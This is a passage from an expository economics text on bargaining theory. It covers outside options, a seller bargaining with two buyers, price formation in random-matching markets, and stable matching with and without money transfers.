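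If the players had to follow a fixed plan of behaviour during the dispute, there would still be a single division, and a player's income would affect it only in rounds when that player had just refused an offer. The proposer has to compensate the responder for the income from refusing but keeps the rest, so the proposer's own income in that round does not matter. Several divisions become possible when behaviour during the dispute can depend on what happened before.

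In the first example, each player can cooperate or not, and payoffs are scaled to a surplus of 100 a round. If both cooperate, each gets 40. If neither does, each gets 0. If only one cooperates, that player loses 20 and the other gets 60. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player does better in the short run by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If the players never cooperate, the bargaining is ordinary alternating offers, and a seller who makes the first offer gets 52.6 when δ = 0.9.

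But another equilibrium gives her only 31.6. In it, neither side cooperates after she refuses an offer. After the buyer refuses one, she cooperates and he doesn't, which gives him 60 for the round and costs her 20. She accepts this because his next offer repays her by permanently raising her share by about 2.2 a round. If he didn't repay her, they would return to the ordinary equilibrium, which is worse for him. Net of the repayment, he in effect earns 60 − 20 = 40 from a dispute, so he bargains like someone with a fixed impasse payoff of 40. As δ approaches 1, his share approaches 70 and hers approaches 30.

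The roles can be reversed, so either player may end up with as little as 30. Busch and Wen prove that if the players are patient enough, every feasible pair of payoffs that gives each of them more than 30 is an equilibrium outcome, including wasteful ones. For example, two players who could share 100 a round may settle so late that each ends up with the equivalent of only 31, because each expects that conceding early would lead to the equilibrium that is worst for the player who conceded.

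The second example is also a prisoner's dilemma, but a player who cooperates alone now loses 110 while the other gets 90. The buyer would have to give up more than he had gained to compensate the seller for cooperating alone. He also wouldn't gain by paying her to cooperate when he does, because she gives up 50 by not exploiting him and he gets only 40. Neither player can therefore get more than 0 in a dispute, and the only equilibrium is immediate agreement on the ordinary shares.

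Whether disputes leave the price undetermined depends on whether one side gains more from the other's restraint than the other loses by it. The size of the surplus makes no difference. The result relies on the players observing each other's conduct during the dispute, including any deliberate randomising, but Busch and Wen argue that relaxing this assumption would narrow the range of outcomes without changing the main conclusions.

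### Experiments with outside options

The principle's predictions differ from those of the older method, which uses the outside option as the disagreement payoff. If a player has an option of 30, the principle predicts that they get 50, and the older method predicts 65. For an option of 60, the predictions are 60 and 80. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested both and reported that the principle performed well compared with the older method.

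Tests with a small outside option give only weak evidence for the reasoning behind the outside option principle, since people who simply like equal splits would also settle on 50. A better test gives one player an option worth 60 out of a surplus of 100. The principle predicts that the other side merely matches the 60 and keeps 40, whereas splitting the gains over both sides' outside options equally would give the player with the option 80.

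Later evidence fits the theory less well. Kahn and Munighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, varied the discount factor, the outside option, the probability that talks would end and who moved first, all in a single design. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and bargainers often wasted part of the surplus. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those who had one seemed to expect this. Still, where the theory predicted a larger difference between two conditions, behaviour tended to differ more as well. This suggests that the theory is more useful for predicting which way a change in the rules will move the split than for predicting the split itself.

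## One seller and two buyers

A seller's usual alternative to one buyer is another buyer. Suppose a seller has one object to sell and two buyers each value it at 100.

If the seller makes a single final offer, a second buyer doesn't raise her price. When both buyers value the object at 100, she asks either of them for 100 and he accepts, as he would if he were alone. When they value it at 150 and 100, she makes her offer to the first and gets 150. If the buyers make the only offers, simultaneously, and she takes the better one, a second buyer does raise the price. A single buyer would offer 0, but two buyers who both value the object at 100 bid the price up to 100.

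That is also the competitive price, where supply equals demand, because at any lower price both buyers want the one object. When both sides make offers, the price they reach may or may not equal the competitive price.

### Whether a buyer can count on his turn

Osborne and Rubinstein compare procedures that differ in when the seller can switch buyers. In the versions below, the seller makes the first offer, offers then alternate, everyone has the same discount factor δ, and both buyers value the object at 100.

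| When the seller may pass to the other buyer | Can a buyer who refuses count on making the next offer? | Price between patient players |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Yes | near 50 |
| By chance, after a buyer refuses her offer | No | near 100 |
| By chance, only after she refuses a buyer's offer | Yes | near 50 |
| By choice, only when she is about to make an offer | Yes | near 50 |
| By choice, only when a buyer is about to make an offer | Only if she stays with him | anything from 50 to 100 |

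Take the second row, and suppose that a buyer's refusal ends the match with probability q, after which his rival makes the next offer. With the value scaled to 1, let x be the price she asks in every round in which she proposes. She accepts δx from either buyer. A buyer who refuses x gains 1 − δx next round if the match survives, and nothing if it doesn't, because his rival buys. He is indifferent when

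1 − x = (1 − q)δ(1 − δx), which gives x = (1 − (1 − q)δ)/(1 − (1 − q)δ²).

With δ = 0.9, the price is 52.6 if a refusal never breaks the match and 92.4 if it does so half the time. For any fixed q above zero, x approaches 1 as δ does. A patient buyer hardly minds waiting a round but does not want to risk losing the object, so he pays nearly all it is worth to him.

The price depends on how q, the chance of losing the match, compares with the loss from one round's delay. At δ = 0.99, a 2 per cent chance of losing the match gives a price of about 75. If matches break at a rate λ and everyone discounts at a rate r, the price under rapid offers is (r + λ)/(2r + λ). With interest at 10 per cent a year and one break a month on average, that is 99.2 out of 100, so even fairly rare interruptions bring the price close to 100.

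If the match can break only after the seller refuses an offer, a buyer who turns down her price x knows that he will make the next offer. If she refuses it, she may be matched with the other buyer, but she would ask either buyer for the same price. The indifference condition and the price are therefore the same as with a single buyer.

### A threat that arrives too late

The seller gains nothing from being able to choose when to switch buyers, instead of leaving it to chance, if she can switch only when it is her turn to propose. We can prove this without assuming that anyone behaves the same way in every round. Let M be the most she gets in any subgame perfect equilibrium when she is about to make an offer.

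1. She accepts any offer above δM, because refusing is never worth more than that. A buyer about to propose can therefore be sure of getting as close as he likes to 1 − δM.

2. A buyer who refuses her offer will be the next to propose. Refusing is worth at least δ(1 − δM) to him, so he never accepts a price above 1 − δ(1 − δM).

3. If he does refuse, he won't offer her more than δM in the next round, which is worth δ²M to her now. That is less than M, so her best equilibrium must involve a sale at once, and M ≤ 1 − δ + δ²M. This gives M ≤ 1/(1 + δ).

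The seller can always ignore one of the buyers, so the lower bound on her share from Rubinstein's two-person game still applies. This bound equals the upper bound, 1/(1 + δ), so she gets exactly that share, the same as she would with one buyer.

The proof breaks down at step 2 if the seller can switch after a buyer has refused, just before he makes his own offer. Whether he gets his turn then depends on her, and she is indifferent between staying and switching because both buyers would offer her δx. She may therefore switch with any probability q from 0 to 1, and each q gives an equilibrium. The formula for chance breaks applies again, with q now part of her strategy, and the prices run from 1/(1 + δ) up to 1. Her threat to switch gets her the whole surplus if buyers believe she will do it, and gains her nothing if they believe she will stay. Neither belief is irrational. *Opting Out* (Sloof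 2005) describes the same contrast for people who can leave the bargaining altogether.

### A price that both buyers hear

In all these procedures the seller talks to one buyer at a time. Osborne and Rubinstein also consider a procedure in which she announces a price to both buyers. If neither accepts, both buyers name prices simultaneously in the next round, and she accepts one or refuses both and announces a price again.

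Suppose the buyers value the object at 150 and 100, and δ = 0.9. In a round in which the buyers name prices, the low-value buyer will bid up to 100, so the high-value buyer has to offer 100 to win and has no reason to offer more. If he refuses the seller's price, he gains 50 a round later, which is worth 45 now. The seller can therefore ask for 105, and he accepts.

In general, if the buyers' values are h and l, the seller gets (1 − δ)h + δl, which approaches l as the players become patient. This holds as long as l is above δh/(1 + δ), about 71 in this example. If the second buyer valued the object at only 60, his bids would not matter, because the high-value buyer would have to offer the seller 71 anyway to keep her from waiting for her own turn to propose. She would then ask for 78.9, the price with one buyer. The rival acts like an outside option of fixed value, but this protocol needs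 no assumption about whether the seller would really leave to deal with him, since he is already part of the bargaining.

### Memory and the competitive price

Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky (1990), in *Decentralized Trading, Strategic Behaviour and the Walrasian Outcome*, study how general the competitive result is when people meet in pairs. Their market has a finite number of traders and no friction, meaning no cost of finding or waiting for another partner. If behaviour depends only on who is still in the market and on the date, the competitive outcome is the only subgame perfect one. If traders also react to whom they are facing and to what happened before, other outcomes are subgame perfect too.

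Suppose delay doesn't reduce anyone's payoff, both buyers value the object at 100, and chance decides which buyer the seller meets each time and who proposes the price. Everyone expects the first buyer to get the object for 30, so the seller and the second buyer part without trading when they meet. If he offers her 60, she refuses, because after such an offer everyone expects her to sell for 100. If she asks him for 60, he refuses, because after such a request everyone expects him to get the object for 0. Nobody gains by deviating, and the same reasoning supports any other price from 0 to 100.

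Abreu and Manea report another result of Rubinstein and Wolinsky's, that when meetings are random and the players discount the future even slightly, the outcome is unique. The seller then expects 84.6 at δ = 0.9 and 98.1 at δ = 0.99. If she chooses whom to meet instead, patient players can still end up at any price from 50 to 100, even with discounting.

### Buyers who value the object differently

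Buyers with equal values are a special case. Abreu and Manea consider buyers who value the good at h and l, with h above l. In each round the seller chooses a buyer, a fair coin decides whether the seller or that buyer proposes, and a refusal leads to another round. In a stationary equilibrium, where nobody reacts to past refusals, the price is max(h/2, l) when the players are patient. The outside option principle gives the same price if selling to the low-value buyer is worth l to the seller.

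With values of 150 and 100 (h = 1.5 and l = 1), the seller's expected payoff approaches 100 as δ approaches 1, whereas Nash's formula with 100 as her breakdown payoff would give 125. If she always chose the high-value buyer, she would expect 75. But a low-value buyer who never expected to be chosen would pay almost 100, so she would switch to him. In equilibrium she chooses the low-value buyer just often enough to be indifferent between the two buyers. At δ = 0.9 she chooses him about 6 per cent of the time and expects 90.5. At δ = 0.99 she chooses him about 1 per cent of the time and expects 99.0. Even a small chance of losing the object makes the high-value buyer pay more, because his loss from waiting is so small by comparison.

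If behaviour need not be stationary, the seller can get any price from h/2 to h, here from 75 to 150. She can't get less than 75, because she can always bargain with the high-value buyer alone.

### The seller who keeps going back

Prices below 100 arise when the seller nearly always returns to a buyer after failing to agree with him. There is an equilibrium of this kind for every expected price from 75 up to about 100. In the one with an expected price of 80 at δ = 0.99, she returns to the low-value buyer 97.0 per cent of the time after failing with him, and to the high-value buyer 99.9 per cent of the time.

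Whichever buyer the seller is talking to expects to get the object, so he doesn't fear his rival and won't pay much. Either buyer accepts a price of 80.8 and offers 79.2 himself. The seller gains nothing by switching, because the other buyer would then expect to get the object and would pay the same price. If she happens to start with the low-value buyer, he gets the object and 50 of the possible surplus is lost.

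Abreu and Manea exclude this behaviour with a condition that limits how much a failed negotiation can change the odds of trading. A failure with a buyer must not multiply his chance of eventually getting the object, relative to his rival's, by more than some fixed number, however large. In the equilibrium just described, the odds are 32 to 1 against the high-value buyer after the seller fails to agree with the low-value buyer. If she then approaches the high-value buyer and fails with him too, the odds become 692 to 1 in his favour. This jump grows without bound as δ approaches 1. Under the condition, the seller gets at least max(h/2, l) when the players are patient.

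### The seller who threatens to waste time

The seller can get a price above 100 by threatening delay. She approaches the high-value buyer and asks for a high price. If he refuses, she and the low-value buyer reject each other's offers for the next T rounds, and then she returns to the high-value buyer. But if she refuses an offer from the high-value buyer, they continue bargaining in the next round.

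A refusal by the buyer delays agreement by T + 1 rounds, and a refusal by the seller delays it by one. The rule for bargainers with different reply times therefore gives the seller a share of (T + 1)/(T + 2) of the surplus. With T = 2 the price approaches 112.5, and with T = 10 it approaches 137.5.

The threat is credible because an early return would change everyone's expectations. Otherwise the seller would rather go back to him at once than waste ten rounds. If she did return early, all three would switch to the stationary equilibrium, in which she gets about 100, so she does better to wait out the delay and collect 137.5. Some equilibria start with the delay. With values of 150 and 100 and very patient players, waiting can use up to a third of the surplus.

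During those T rounds, the seller wants her current negotiation to fail. A second condition rules this out by requiring that a failed negotiation never improve her prospects enough to make up for the lost round. Under both conditions, the price between patient players must approach max(h/2, l), and the high-value buyer almost certainly gets the object.

Neither condition is enough alone. The loyal seller meets the second condition, because her prospects never change, and the seller who threatens delay meets the first. A more ordinary-looking strategy also meets the second. If the high-value buyer refuses, the seller tosses a coin in the next round and sells to the low-value buyer if it comes up heads. Refusing then gives the high-value buyer only half of the 50 he could otherwise expect, so he pays 125. This strategy breaks the first condition, because after a second refusal the seller would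 go back to choosing him almost every time.

Abreu and Manea don't insist on either condition and suggest that people applying the theory ask how often a seller in their market returns to someone who has refused her. The threat of delay seems weaker than loyalty. Once the fruitless talks begin, the seller and the high-value buyer would both gain by ending them, and the low-value buyer would lose nothing. Loyalty is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because ending it would hurt the buyer who benefits from it. A company that grants one bidder a period of exclusive talks, and tends to renew it, behaves somewhat like the loyal seller.

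### When chance chooses the buyer

Suppose the seller cannot choose whom she meets, and each round matches her with either buyer with equal probability. She then can't carry out a threat to avoid the high-value buyer for ten rounds or to keep returning to the low-value one. If l is below h/2 and the players are patient, the outcome is unique and the price is near h/2, because she does better to wait for the high-value buyer, whom she will probably meet soon, than to accept l.

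Hendon and Tranæs (1991), in *Sequential bargaining in a market with one seller and two different buyers*, concluded that no subgame perfect equilibrium in stationary strategies exists when the low-value buyer's value is between h/2 and h. With values of 150 and 100 and patient players, a seller who sold to whichever buyer she met would expect a price near 125, so she should turn down the low-value buyer, who can pay at most 100. If she always waited for the high-value buyer, she would expect about 75, so she should accept almost 100 from the low-value buyer. Abreu and Manea solve this problem by letting players accept some offers only part of the time. At δ = 0.99, about 2 per cent of the seller's meetings with the low-value buyer end in a sale, which keeps her expected price at about 101. This price approaches 100 as δ approaches 1.

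Other equilibria remain, including some found by Hendon and Tranæs in which the low-value buyer is very likely to get the object, however small the friction. Abreu and Manea show that the seller can still get close to 150 if, after the high-value buyer refuses, she will sell to his rival if she meets the rival next. They also construct an equilibrium that gives her 95.9 and prove that she gets at least 87.5 in every equilibrium when players are patient. They conjecture that the minimum is 95.9, compared with 75 when she chose her own partner.

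If both buyers value the object at 100, random meetings guarantee a patient seller 100. If one buyer's value rises to 150, the price can be lower, as in the equilibrium at 95.9. The low-value buyer, who gains nothing when both values are 100, gains about 4 in that equilibrium. His gain in equilibria of this type is largest, about 4.6, when the other buyer's value is near 132, and it falls to zero when that value reaches 200.

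The construction rewards players heavily for refusing unexpected offers, so neither side dares to propose a better deal. To restore the principle here, Abreu and Manea require that a failed negotiation never improve either participant's prospects, and that meeting the wrong buyer leave the seller no worse off than a one-round delay would.

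## Large markets with random meetings

A seller with two known buyers can play one against the other, and a refusal can change what all three expect. In a large market of strangers, the next buyer she meets doesn't know whom she has turned down, so her only alternative to a deal is to wait for that meeting. Economists' models give different answers about whether prices in such a market become competitive as the loss from waiting shrinks.

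Suppose that in each period a seller meets a buyer with probability α and a buyer meets a seller with probability β. The object is worth 0 to every seller and 1 to every buyer. In each meeting, the seller proposes the price with probability q and the buyer proposes it with probability 1 − q. If the other trader refuses, the two separate. Everyone has the same discount factor δ, and newcomers replace the traders who leave, so α and β stay constant.

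Let S be the payoff that a seller expects at the start of a period and B the payoff that a buyer expects. A responder accepts anything at least as good as waiting, which is worth δS to a seller and δB to a buyer. Agreement therefore creates a gain over waiting of G = 1 − δS − δB, and the proposer keeps all of it. A seller gets to propose with probability αq per period and a buyer with probability β(1 − q), so

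S = δS + αqG and B = δB + β(1 − q)G.

The ratio of S to B is therefore αq to β(1 − q). Adding the equations gives S + B = k/(1 − δ + δk), where k = αq + β(1 − q), and this approaches 1 as δ does. The seller's limiting share is

αq / (αq + β(1 − q)).

Each side's share is proportional to how often its members make offers. If α and β are equal, the seller's share is q, the same as when two people bargain alone and the proposer is chosen at random.

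Since every meeting involves one seller and one buyer, α/β equals the number of buyers per seller. With two sellers for every buyer, a fair coin choosing the proposer, and buyers who meet a seller every period (α = 0.5, β = 1), sellers ask for 41.9 and buyers offer 29.0 at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99, the prices are 34.2 and 32.9, and both approach 33.3 as δ approaches 1. The table gives the limiting price for other cases.

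| Who proposes | Two sellers per buyer | Equal numbers | Two buyers per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller always | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Seller half the time | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Seller a third of the time | 20 | 33 | 50 |
| Competitive price for the traders present | 0 | any from 0 to 100 | 100 |

### Diamond's paradox

When sellers make every offer, q is 1 and B is 0, and the price is 100 for any δ and any number of sellers. A buyer who rejects that price only meets another seller who asks for 100. The result goes back to *A Model of Price Adjustment* by Diamond (1971), who thought it a mistake to look only for adjustment processes that end in competitive equilibrium.

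The usual version replaces discounting with search costs. Many shops sell the same good, which every buyer values at 100. A buyer sees one price free and pays 1 to visit each further shop. Suppose the lowest price is 40. The shop charging it could raise its price to 40.90 and keep all its customers, because leaving costs 1 and no other shop charges less than 40. So neither 40 nor any other price below 100 can be the lowest price in equilibrium. *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search* (2025) describes this as a hold-up problem, in which a buyer who has already paid to reach a shop will accept a price slightly above the one he expected.

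A search cost of one cent leads to the same price as a search cost of 1. With no search cost, buyers would go to the cheapest shop, and competition would drive the price to 0. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Price Search* (2014) call the result with a positive search cost the mirror image of Bertrand's, the standard model in which competing firms price at cost. If the first visit also cost something, buyers who expected to pay 100 would stay at home and the market would close.

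### Waiting traders or new arrivals?

With a fair coin, the limiting share becomes α/(α + β). *Equilibrium in a Market with Sequential Bargaining* (Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1985) made this case famous. In that paper, a pair stays together after a refusal until one of them meets somebody new, but the limit is the same. With 200 sellers and 100 buyers, the price approaches 33 as the friction disappears. The competitive price is 0, because sellers would undercut each other if all 300 could trade in one place.

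Gale (1987), in *Limit theorems for markets with sequential bargaining*, disputed the comparison. He argued that the number of traders waiting depends on how fast people trade, so it can't serve as the economy's supply and demand, and that the right benchmark is the flow of people entering. Each sale removes one seller and one buyer, so a market that stays the same size must receive equal numbers of each. When sellers who value the object at 0 and buyers who value it at 100 arrive in equal numbers, any price from 0 to 100, including 33, balances the flows of supply and demand.

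I think Gale is right about the definition, though that matters a little less here because any price would have passed the test. Supply and demand don't determine the price in this case, so the rules of meeting and proposing do.

A market that everyone enters at the start, with no newcomers afterwards, has no such ambiguity, because the stock and the flow are the same people. Suppose two sellers and one buyer enter and meet at random, the mirror image of the earlier case of one seller and two buyers. Each seller expects 7.7 at δ = 0.9 and 1.0 at δ = 0.99. If newcomers replaced traders who left, she would expect 32.3 and 33.2, because a seller left out of a meeting would meet another buyer later. Without newcomers, the other seller's sale ends her chances, so she will accept very little when it is her turn, and the price goes to 0 as δ approaches 1. The same applies whenever a fixed group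 has more sellers than buyers, because some sellers must end up with nothing. Gale had proved a much more general result in 1986, for people who hold several goods and keep trading in pairs until they are satisfied.

### Why the price balances the flow

Gale's benchmark becomes a meaningful test when traders differ. Suppose 100 sellers and 100 buyers arrive each period, with costs and values spread evenly from 0 to 100. A price of 50 balances the flow, since 50 sellers and 50 buyers are willing to trade at that price. At 40, there would be 60 willing buyers and only 40 willing sellers, so a third of these buyers would have to leave without trading.

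Satterthwaite and Shneyerov (2008), in *Convergence to perfect competition of a dynamic matching and bargaining market*, explain why the price cannot settle at 40. In their model nobody knows anyone else's cost or value, sellers take bids from whichever buyers they meet, and traders who fail to agree risk having to leave. As meetings become more frequent, everyone can hold out for a good price, so all trades take place within a narrowing band. If that band closed in on 40, some buyers with values a little above 40 would usually leave without buying. But one of them could raise his bid by a few cents, to the top of the band, and be sure to buy. He would gain more from the sure purchase than he lost by bidding a few cents more, so the original bids could not be an equilibrium.

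In a companion model from 2007, traders pay a fee for each period they stay in the market. Anyone who finds it worth entering also finds it worth staying until they trade, so every entrant eventually trades. This requires equal numbers of buyers and sellers to enter, which happens only at the competitive price.

### Lauermann's conditions

These arguments are specific to their models. In *Dynamic Matching and Bargaining Games*, Lauermann (2011) looked for conditions that would apply to all of them. He started from a 1971 theorem by Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik about feasible outcomes, in which as many buyers as sellers trade and sellers receive what buyers pay. A feasible outcome is competitive exactly when, for every pair of a buyer and a seller, their combined expected gain is at least what they would gain by trading with each other.

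That is hard to apply to random meetings, because people who trade quickly are rarely there to be met. In Lauermann's example, two sellers with a cost of 0 arrive each period, along with one buyer who values the good at 100 and one who values it at 10. Sellers see each buyer's value, make all the offers and ask everybody for 100. The high-value buyer pays this at his first meeting, and the low-value buyer never buys. Half the sellers never sell, so each seller expects 50. A seller and a high-value buyer together expect 50, although they could gain 100 by trading with each other. Competition does not close this gap, because high-value buyers are so scarce. If traders who fail to trade leave with a probability of 1 per cent per period, 100 low-value buyers are waiting for every high-value one.

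Lauermann therefore asks for less. A feasible sequence of outcomes approaches the competitive one, as the probability of having to leave goes to zero, if and only if its limit meets four conditions (he also needs a technical restriction on how erratic the outcomes can be):

- Monotonicity: buyers with higher values are at least as likely to trade as buyers with lower ones, and the same goes for sellers with lower costs.
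- No rent extraction: traders keep the benefit of a high value or a low cost. If a buyer who values the good at 60 is sure to buy, one who values it at 100 must gain 40 more than he does.
- Availability: traders who are not sure to trade are easy to meet.
- Weak pairwise efficiency: a buyer and a seller who are both easy to meet together expect at least what they would gain by trading with each other.

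For example, suppose that only buyers with values above 60 and sellers with costs below 40 are sure to trade. Those in between are available, so efficiency applies to them, and a buyer at 60 and a seller at 40 together expect at least 20. By the condition on rents, a buyer at 90 expects 30 more than the buyer at 60, and a seller with a cost of 10 expects 30 more than the seller at 40. Together they expect at least 80, their full gain from trading with each other, even if they almost never meet. The same calculation works for every pair, and the theorem of Shapley and Shubik completes the argument. Monotonicity adds little beyond making the convergence exact.

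Availability usually holds because people who have trouble trading stay in the market longer. They come to make up a large share of it, so others often meet them at random. The main exception is a market in which people decide whether to enter. If nobody else enters, nobody has a reason to, so an empty market is an equilibrium, and the last two conditions fail there.

### Where the other models go wrong

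Diamond's case fails because buyers earn no rents. When sellers make every offer and know what each buyer will pay, a buyer who values the good at 100 gains nothing, and neither does one who values it at 60. Lauermann shows that either of two changes fixes this. If buyers sometimes make offers, the buyer at 100 can make the same offers as the buyer at 60, and so gains at least 40 more when both are sure to trade. If sellers can't see buyers' values, the buyer at 100 can likewise copy the other buyer's replies. So when sellers make every offer, the market becomes competitive if values are private but not if sellers know them. This contrasts with the usual lesson from two-person bargaining, that private information destroys gains from trade. Lauermann adds, without a full proof, that a chance of meeting two sellers at once would also be enough.

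The result holds even if buyers make only a small share of the offers. This is consistent with the limiting-share formula, in which a seller who proposes nine times out of ten does much better than one who proposes half the time, because the formula takes α and β as given. When values differ and the flow of arrivals is fixed, a high price discourages buyers and attracts sellers, so sellers accumulate and find it harder to meet a buyer. With q = 0.9, the formula gives an even split if nine sellers are waiting for each buyer. In Lauermann's setting, roughly speaking, the longer queue of sellers offsets their advantage from making most of the offers.

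Judged by the traders waiting in it, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's 1985 market meets the four conditions, but it fails on feasibility. All 200 sellers eventually find a buyer, which would be impossible if the 200 sellers and 100 buyers were the whole economy. Lauermann attributes a similar failure in Gianni De Fraja and József Sákovics's 2001 model to the same cause.

Weak pairwise efficiency can fail because players observe earlier meetings and react to them. In the finite market that Rubinstein and Wolinsky studied in 1990, such reactions can support any price. In a large anonymous market, players don't learn of deviations, so they can't react to them.

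It also fails when both sides name prices at the same time, as in Roberto Serrano's 2002 model. If everyone expects trade only at 70, a buyer gains nothing by bidding 60, because no seller will accept it. The price can therefore stay at 70 even when the competitive price is 50. For the same reason, Nash's game of simultaneous demands doesn't determine a single price.

Satterthwaite and Shneyerov attribute Serrano's result to other features of his market. It shrinks as people trade because no new traders arrive, and its prices come in discrete steps. Serrano observed that the model looks much more competitive without the restrictions on prices and types. But Shneyerov and Wong (2006), in *The Rate of Convergence to Perfect Competition of Matching and Bargaining Mechanisms*, studied a market with steady arrivals and unrestricted prices, and found that simultaneous bidding still has some equilibria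 that never become competitive. So shrinking numbers and discrete prices can't fully explain the problem, though they may make it worse.

### How small must the friction be?

Shneyerov and Wong also studied how fast prices converge, assuming private values, a cost of staying in the market, and bargaining rules that let each side secure some chance of making a final offer. In every equilibrium with trade, as meetings become more frequent, the gap between what traders get and what they would get under perfect competition shrinks at least in proportion to the time between meetings. No other bargaining rule has a faster worst-case rate. This bound does not depend on how costs and values are distributed, so it applies equally to markets where most traders have little to gain.

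In the simple market with identical traders, the spread between what sellers ask and what buyers offer is also roughly proportional to 1 − δ. With two sellers per buyer and a fair coin, the spread is 12.9 at δ = 0.9, 1.3 at δ = 0.99 and 0.13 at δ = 0.999.

These results assume that frictions shrink at the same pace for everyone. According to Muthoo's *Sequential Bargaining and Competition* (1993), the relative size of frictions can matter a great deal even when all of them are negligible, and a market may need some frictions to be large compared with others before it becomes competitive. The limiting-share formula shows how. If sellers discount at rate r₁ and buyers at r₂, αq becomes αq/r₁ and β(1 − q) becomes β(1 − q)/r₂. With equal numbers of buyers and sellers and a fair coin, the split is the same as between two people bargaining alone, so it depends only on the ratio of the two rates,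 however small they are. With two sellers per buyer, the price gets close to 0 only if sellers are far more impatient than buyers.

### Markets with few traders

Most of these models assume so many traders that one refusal has no effect on the market. *Bargaining and Matching in Small Markets* (Wooders, 1994) examines markets where a refusal does have an effect. In each period n buyers and n sellers arrive, and the market starts with some extra sellers. Every buyer meets a seller, so a seller's chance of a meeting is λ, the ratio of buyers to sellers. If she and a buyer fail to agree, he is still there next period, which raises her chance of a meeting to μ. When traders are patient, the price is λ/(2λ + 1 − μ).

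With one buyer and one seller arriving per period and one extra seller, λ is 1/2 and μ is 2/3, so the price is 37.5. In a large market with the same λ, μ equals λ and the price is 33.3. With ten buyers and ten sellers arriving per period and ten extra sellers, the price is 33.9, so the large-market model looks like a good approximation.

The price depends on how traders meet after a refusal. Wooders constructs ways of matching traders that make a seller almost sure of a meeting in the period after a failed negotiation. The price then approaches 50 as μ approaches 1, however many traders there are. Since refusals never happen in equilibrium, an observer would record the same meetings in both markets, and so couldn't tell from data on how often traders meet whether a price of 50 fits the theory.

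In Wooders's market, traders arrive at a steady rate and every meeting ends in a sale. *Bargaining in Small Dynamic Markets* (Dilmé, 2022) lets traders arrive at random, as they might in one neighbourhood's housing market. Some meetings end without a sale, even though all buyers are alike, all sellers are alike, and everyone knows the state of the market. When sellers outnumber buyers, a seller may prefer to let another seller trade first if she expects the next state of the market to suit her better. When meetings are very frequent, the price hardly depends on who makes the offers. It is approximately the discounted share of future time in which buyers will outnumber sellers, calculated as if one trader on the side with more traders held out.

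Suppose buyers will outnumber sellers for exactly one year, after which sellers will permanently outnumber buyers. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the price today is about 9.5, although sellers are scarce. A buyer who values the object at 100 can get it for nothing by waiting a year, which is worth 90.5 to him now, so he won't pay more than 9.5. The price then falls to 0 over the year, at the rate that keeps buyers indifferent about when they buy. In Dilmé's model the price tends to fall whenever buyers are in excess and to rise whenever sellers are, and identical objects sell at different prices on different dates even when finding a partner takes almost no time. If traders arrive very often, the delays disappear and the current numbers of buyers and sellers no longer affect the price.

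## Matching among partners of different value

In most of the markets described so far, the main question was the price. Who deals with whom often matters too, because a firm may suit one worker better than another, and two buyers may value the same house differently. The rules about offers can then affect which pairs form and how each pair divides its surplus.

### Offers without money

Suppose first that two workers, Eve and Frank, can work for two firms, North and South. Wages are fixed, so each worker and firm cares only about whom they match with. Eve prefers North and Frank prefers South, but North prefers Frank and South prefers Eve. All four would rather have either partner than none.

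A matching is stable if no worker and firm would both rather have each other than their current partners. There are two stable matchings here. In one, both workers get their first choice, and in the other, both firms do.

In 1962 Lloyd Shapley and David Gale (not the Gale who studied flows of traders) described a procedure that always finds a stable matching. Everyone on one side proposes to their first choice. Each person or firm on the other side keeps the best proposal so far and turns down the rest. Those turned down propose to their next choice, and this continues until nobody has a new proposal to make. If the workers propose, Eve applies to North and Frank to South. Each firm keeps its only application, so both workers get their first choices. If the firms propose instead, both firms get their first choices.

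Everyone on the proposing side ends up with the best partner they have in any stable matching. Suppose the workers propose, and consider the first time a firm turns down a worker it has in some stable matching M. The firm must be keeping a second worker whom it prefers. The second worker applies to firms in order of preference and has not yet been turned down by any firm they have in a stable matching, so they prefer this firm to their partner in M. The firm and the second worker would then both leave their partners in M, which contradicts its stability. So no worker is ever turned down by a firm they have in a stable matching, and each gets the best such firm. By a similar argument, each firm ends up with the worst partner it has in any stable matching.

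When participants make offers freely, without a set procedure, they may keep changing partners forever. For example, Eve may start out matched with North while the others are unmatched. North drops Eve for Frank, Frank leaves North for South, South drops Frank for Eve, and Eve leaves South for North, which restores the original matching. Each move makes both members of the new pair better off.

### What people do without a procedure

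Echenique, Robinson-Cortés and Yariv (2023), in *An Experimental Study of Decentralized Matching*, tested whether people get caught in such cycles. Each main market had eight people on each side, and everyone could see what each possible match would pay both partners. Participants could not transfer money to each other. Anyone could make an offer at any time, even to someone who already had a partner, and accepting a new offer undid the old match. The market closed after 30 seconds without an offer. In another version, only one side could make offers.

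The table shows how many markets ended in a stable matching.

| Stable partners per person | Both sides make offers | One side makes offers |
|---|---|---|
| One | 27 of 30 | 7 of 9 |
| Two, for most people | 33 of 35 | 14 of 19 |
| Three | 15 of 20 | 5 of 15 |
| All markets | 75 of 85 (88%) | 26 of 43 (60%) |

When both sides could make offers, the markets reached their final matching in 1.6 minutes on average, so cycles were not much of a problem. People seem to have avoided them partly by rejecting some offers that would have paid them more at that moment. In every type of market, stable matchings were less common when only one side could make offers. Gale and Shapley's procedure, in which only one side proposes, always produces a stable matching, but it requires proposers to work down a list and receivers to keep the best offer so far. The experiment required neither. The one-sided figures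 rest on few markets, especially for people with three stable partners.

The right to propose also affected which stable matching emerged. In markets where most people had two stable partners, the share of stable outcomes that were the best one for a given side rose from 27 per cent when both sides could make offers to 86 per cent when only that side could. Where everyone had three stable partners, however, 80 per cent of the stable outcomes gave everyone their middle one, whether one side or both made offers. The side with more to lose from a worse partner also got its favourite partners more often, although the size of the payoffs plays no part in the definition of stability.

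### Adding money

If partners can bargain over money, a less valuable partner can compensate by accepting a smaller share of the surplus. This is an assignment market, in which each possible pair has its own surplus and each trader can deal with only one partner. An outcome is stable if nobody gets less than zero and no two traders together get less than the surplus they could create as a pair.

A market with two sellers and two buyers shows what this condition determines. The strong seller's object is worth 100 to the weak buyer and y to the strong buyer. The weak seller's object is worth 100 to the strong buyer and nothing to the weak buyer. No trader has any costs. Each strong trader therefore has two possible partners, and each weak trader has one. If y is below 200, the most valuable arrangement is for each strong trader to deal with a weak one, which creates a total of 200, compared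 with y if the two strong traders deal with each other.

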